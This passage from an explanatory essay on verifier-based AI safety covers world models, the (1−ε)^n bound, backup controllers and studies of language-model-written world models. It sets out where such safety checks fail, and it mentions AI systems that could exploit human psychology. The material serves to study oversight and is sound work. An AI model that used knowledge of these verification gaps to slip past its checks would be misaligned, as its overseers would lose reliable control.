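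Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can list a range of possible behaviours instead of predicting what people will do. The verifier must then show that the action is safe under each of them. In the example, the range would include customers who ignore the notice, so the verifier wouldn't approve an action that relies on the notice.

The operators could go further and install software that discards repeat requests above 1 per cent of the queue each minute. With a queue of 24,000, at most 240 repeat requests would get through each minute, so the queue would clear whether or not customers read the notice. Omohundro similarly says that the aim is to design systems that people can trust, as engineers already do in a complicated world. Designing the system to limit people's effect on it is probably the best reply to the problem of reactive people, but operators can do this only if they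 control the channel through which people affect the system. For example, a company can limit requests to its own website but not its competitors' responses to a price cut.

Ammann concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless those actions average out. If 10,000 customers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of retrying, the total will almost always be within about 100 of 3,000. But if they all read the same rumour, nearly all of them may retry, or almost none. Market panics and bank runs are hard to forecast for the same reason.

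Another commenter asks "how one produces a sound overapproximation of human psychology", since the proposal is meant to cover AI systems that can exploit human psychology. Experts probably couldn't list every way such a system could influence someone. Restricting what the system can send to people is more realistic, and Ammann says the approach isn't promising for chatbots.

### Too few cases to test on

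Operators may restart a service hundreds of times a year, but a company may enter a new market only once in several years. By the time it has entered ten markets, its products, competitors and customers may all have changed, so the early entries provide little evidence about how the next will turn out.

A formula from Dalrymple and colleagues shows how much evidence a guarantee can require. If a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved a plan safe for n steps in the model, the plan should be safe in reality with probability at least

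(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, this is only about 60 per cent. Showing that ε is no higher than 0.01 would take about 300 independent steps without an error, as with the rare disasters in the seventh section. The formula makes the model's uncertainty explicit, but somebody still has to estimate ε, and the company can't get 300 tests from a market it enters once.

Ammann proposes making guarantees for shorter periods. In one design, an advanced controller runs a system, with a simpler backup available. The verifier only has to check that, for the next couple of steps, the system stays in a state from which the backup could recover it. Shorter periods also make testing easier, because data from one hour-long incident can be used to test many two-minute forecasts, although their errors will be related.

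The approach is promising for power grids and supply chains, which Ammann considers good applications. It helps much less with decisions that take a year to show results or that have no backup. For example, a company can't return to its previous state two minutes after announcing a merger.

Experts can also test parts of a model separately. A company that has never entered a particular market may still have thousands of records of how customers respond to prices. Experts can use these records to check whether the model's price response is badly wrong, but not whether the model is mistaken about how its parts interact.

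### When a language model writes the world model

Writing a new world model by hand for every situation is impractical, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on nine simple games with known rules. Each language model made three attempts at each game, producing 135 world models in total. Every world model had to specify the players, the possible states and actions, the probability of moving from one state to another, and what each player observes.

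The researchers then ran several checks, including a *mechanical audit* of whether each world model runs and is internally consistent, for example whether its probabilities add up to one. Of the 135 models, 134 passed. The audit is close to verification, since it can show that a program is well formed but not that it describes the right game.

They also compared each world model's structure with a reference that they had written themselves, up to three moves from the start. They matched states, actions and players by their role, so different names didn't count as errors. *Coverage* is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces, and *precision* is the share of the generated model's structure that the reference supports. The *structural F1 score* combines them:

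F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision).

A perfect match with the reference scores 1. A model that reproduces 80 per cent of the reference but adds so much extra structure that its precision is 20 per cent scores 0.32.

Only 28 of the 134 valid models matched their reference exactly. The mean F1 was 0.366 overall and about 0.20 for the 106 that did not match exactly. All 27 models from Claude Opus 5 passed the audit, but they had the lowest mean F1, at 0.171, mostly because they added structure. In one game, Claude Opus 5 invented bid amounts that the rules explicitly excluded, and its model grew to 101 states.

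A separate automated checklist of the expected content passed all 135 game models. It therefore missed the differences that the structural comparison found.

The errors were different in open-ended situations, such as decisions about scarce resources. Only 104 of 135 models passed the mechanical audit, and four of the five language models tended to leave out expected structure rather than add extra structure. These scores aren't directly comparable with the game scores, because the references were lists of expected features instead of complete models.

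Structural errors matter because software calculates safety from the world model, not the real situation. Djaffal and colleagues mention *reachability* (which states an action can lead to), *reversibility* (whether the system can return to an earlier state) and *empowerment* (how much people can still influence what happens). In the retry example with 24,000 requests waiting, the simulator without retries puts the probability that the service will still be down after an hour at zero. Adding the missing arrow raises it to one. A correct verifier would therefore approve the restart under the first model and reject it under the second.

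Extra structure can be just as harmful. If a language model invents a backup that doesn't exist, deleting a database will look reversible.

However, the result doesn't mean that 106 of the 134 models would lead to bad decisions. The F1 score also penalises harmless differences, such as describing one state as two. Djaffal and colleagues didn't measure the effect on planning. Mean scores ranged from 0.095 to 0.634 across the games, and the researchers suggest that some games may have several reasonable descriptions. An exact match shows only that a language model agrees with the researchers' reference, which could also be wrong in a real company or market.

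### When exact execution removes model error

In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about world models written as code. Their software, OpenWorld, uses a language model to turn a set of rules into a program that computes the next state. OpenWorld accepts the program if it has the required form and meets certain conditions in test runs, such as never letting a queue's length become negative. A second language model can also review the program.

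They tested this on three small worlds that already had correct, hand-written programs. The accepted programs exactly reproduced all 24 test runs, each 20 steps long. When a language model predicted each next state itself, it got none of the 24 runs completely right.

Small errors accumulate when a model predicts one step at a time. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of error, only about 36 per cent of 20-step runs will be error-free. A program that contains the right rules avoids this because it applies them identically at every step. Schwoebel and colleagues therefore say that model error doesn't affect the score when OpenWorld evaluates a policy.

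This holds if the program follows the same rules as the real system in every state that matters and starts from the right state. These conditions are realistic for a board game, or for checking whether a code change passes a fixed set of tests. They don't hold for the invented service if its program leaves out retries. That program would apply its own rules exactly but compute the wrong queue length. Because the length would never be negative, the program would still pass the check.

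Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that "verified" means a program passed its checks, not that it matches the real dynamics. They say any remaining error lies in the rules or in how the system reads the current state. The checks can also miss mistakes in turning correct rules into code. With a small, weak language model, the checks accepted every program, although none handled every branch of the rules correctly.

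Operators can still use code to model the parts of an open-ended setting that follow written rules, such as who may approve a refund or how many requests a server accepts. Dalrymple and colleagues allow one system to combine strict models of its engineered parts with weaker models of its dealings with people. The invented service's operators could prove that the request limiter works as written, but they would need to observe real customers to learn how many give up and shop elsewhere.
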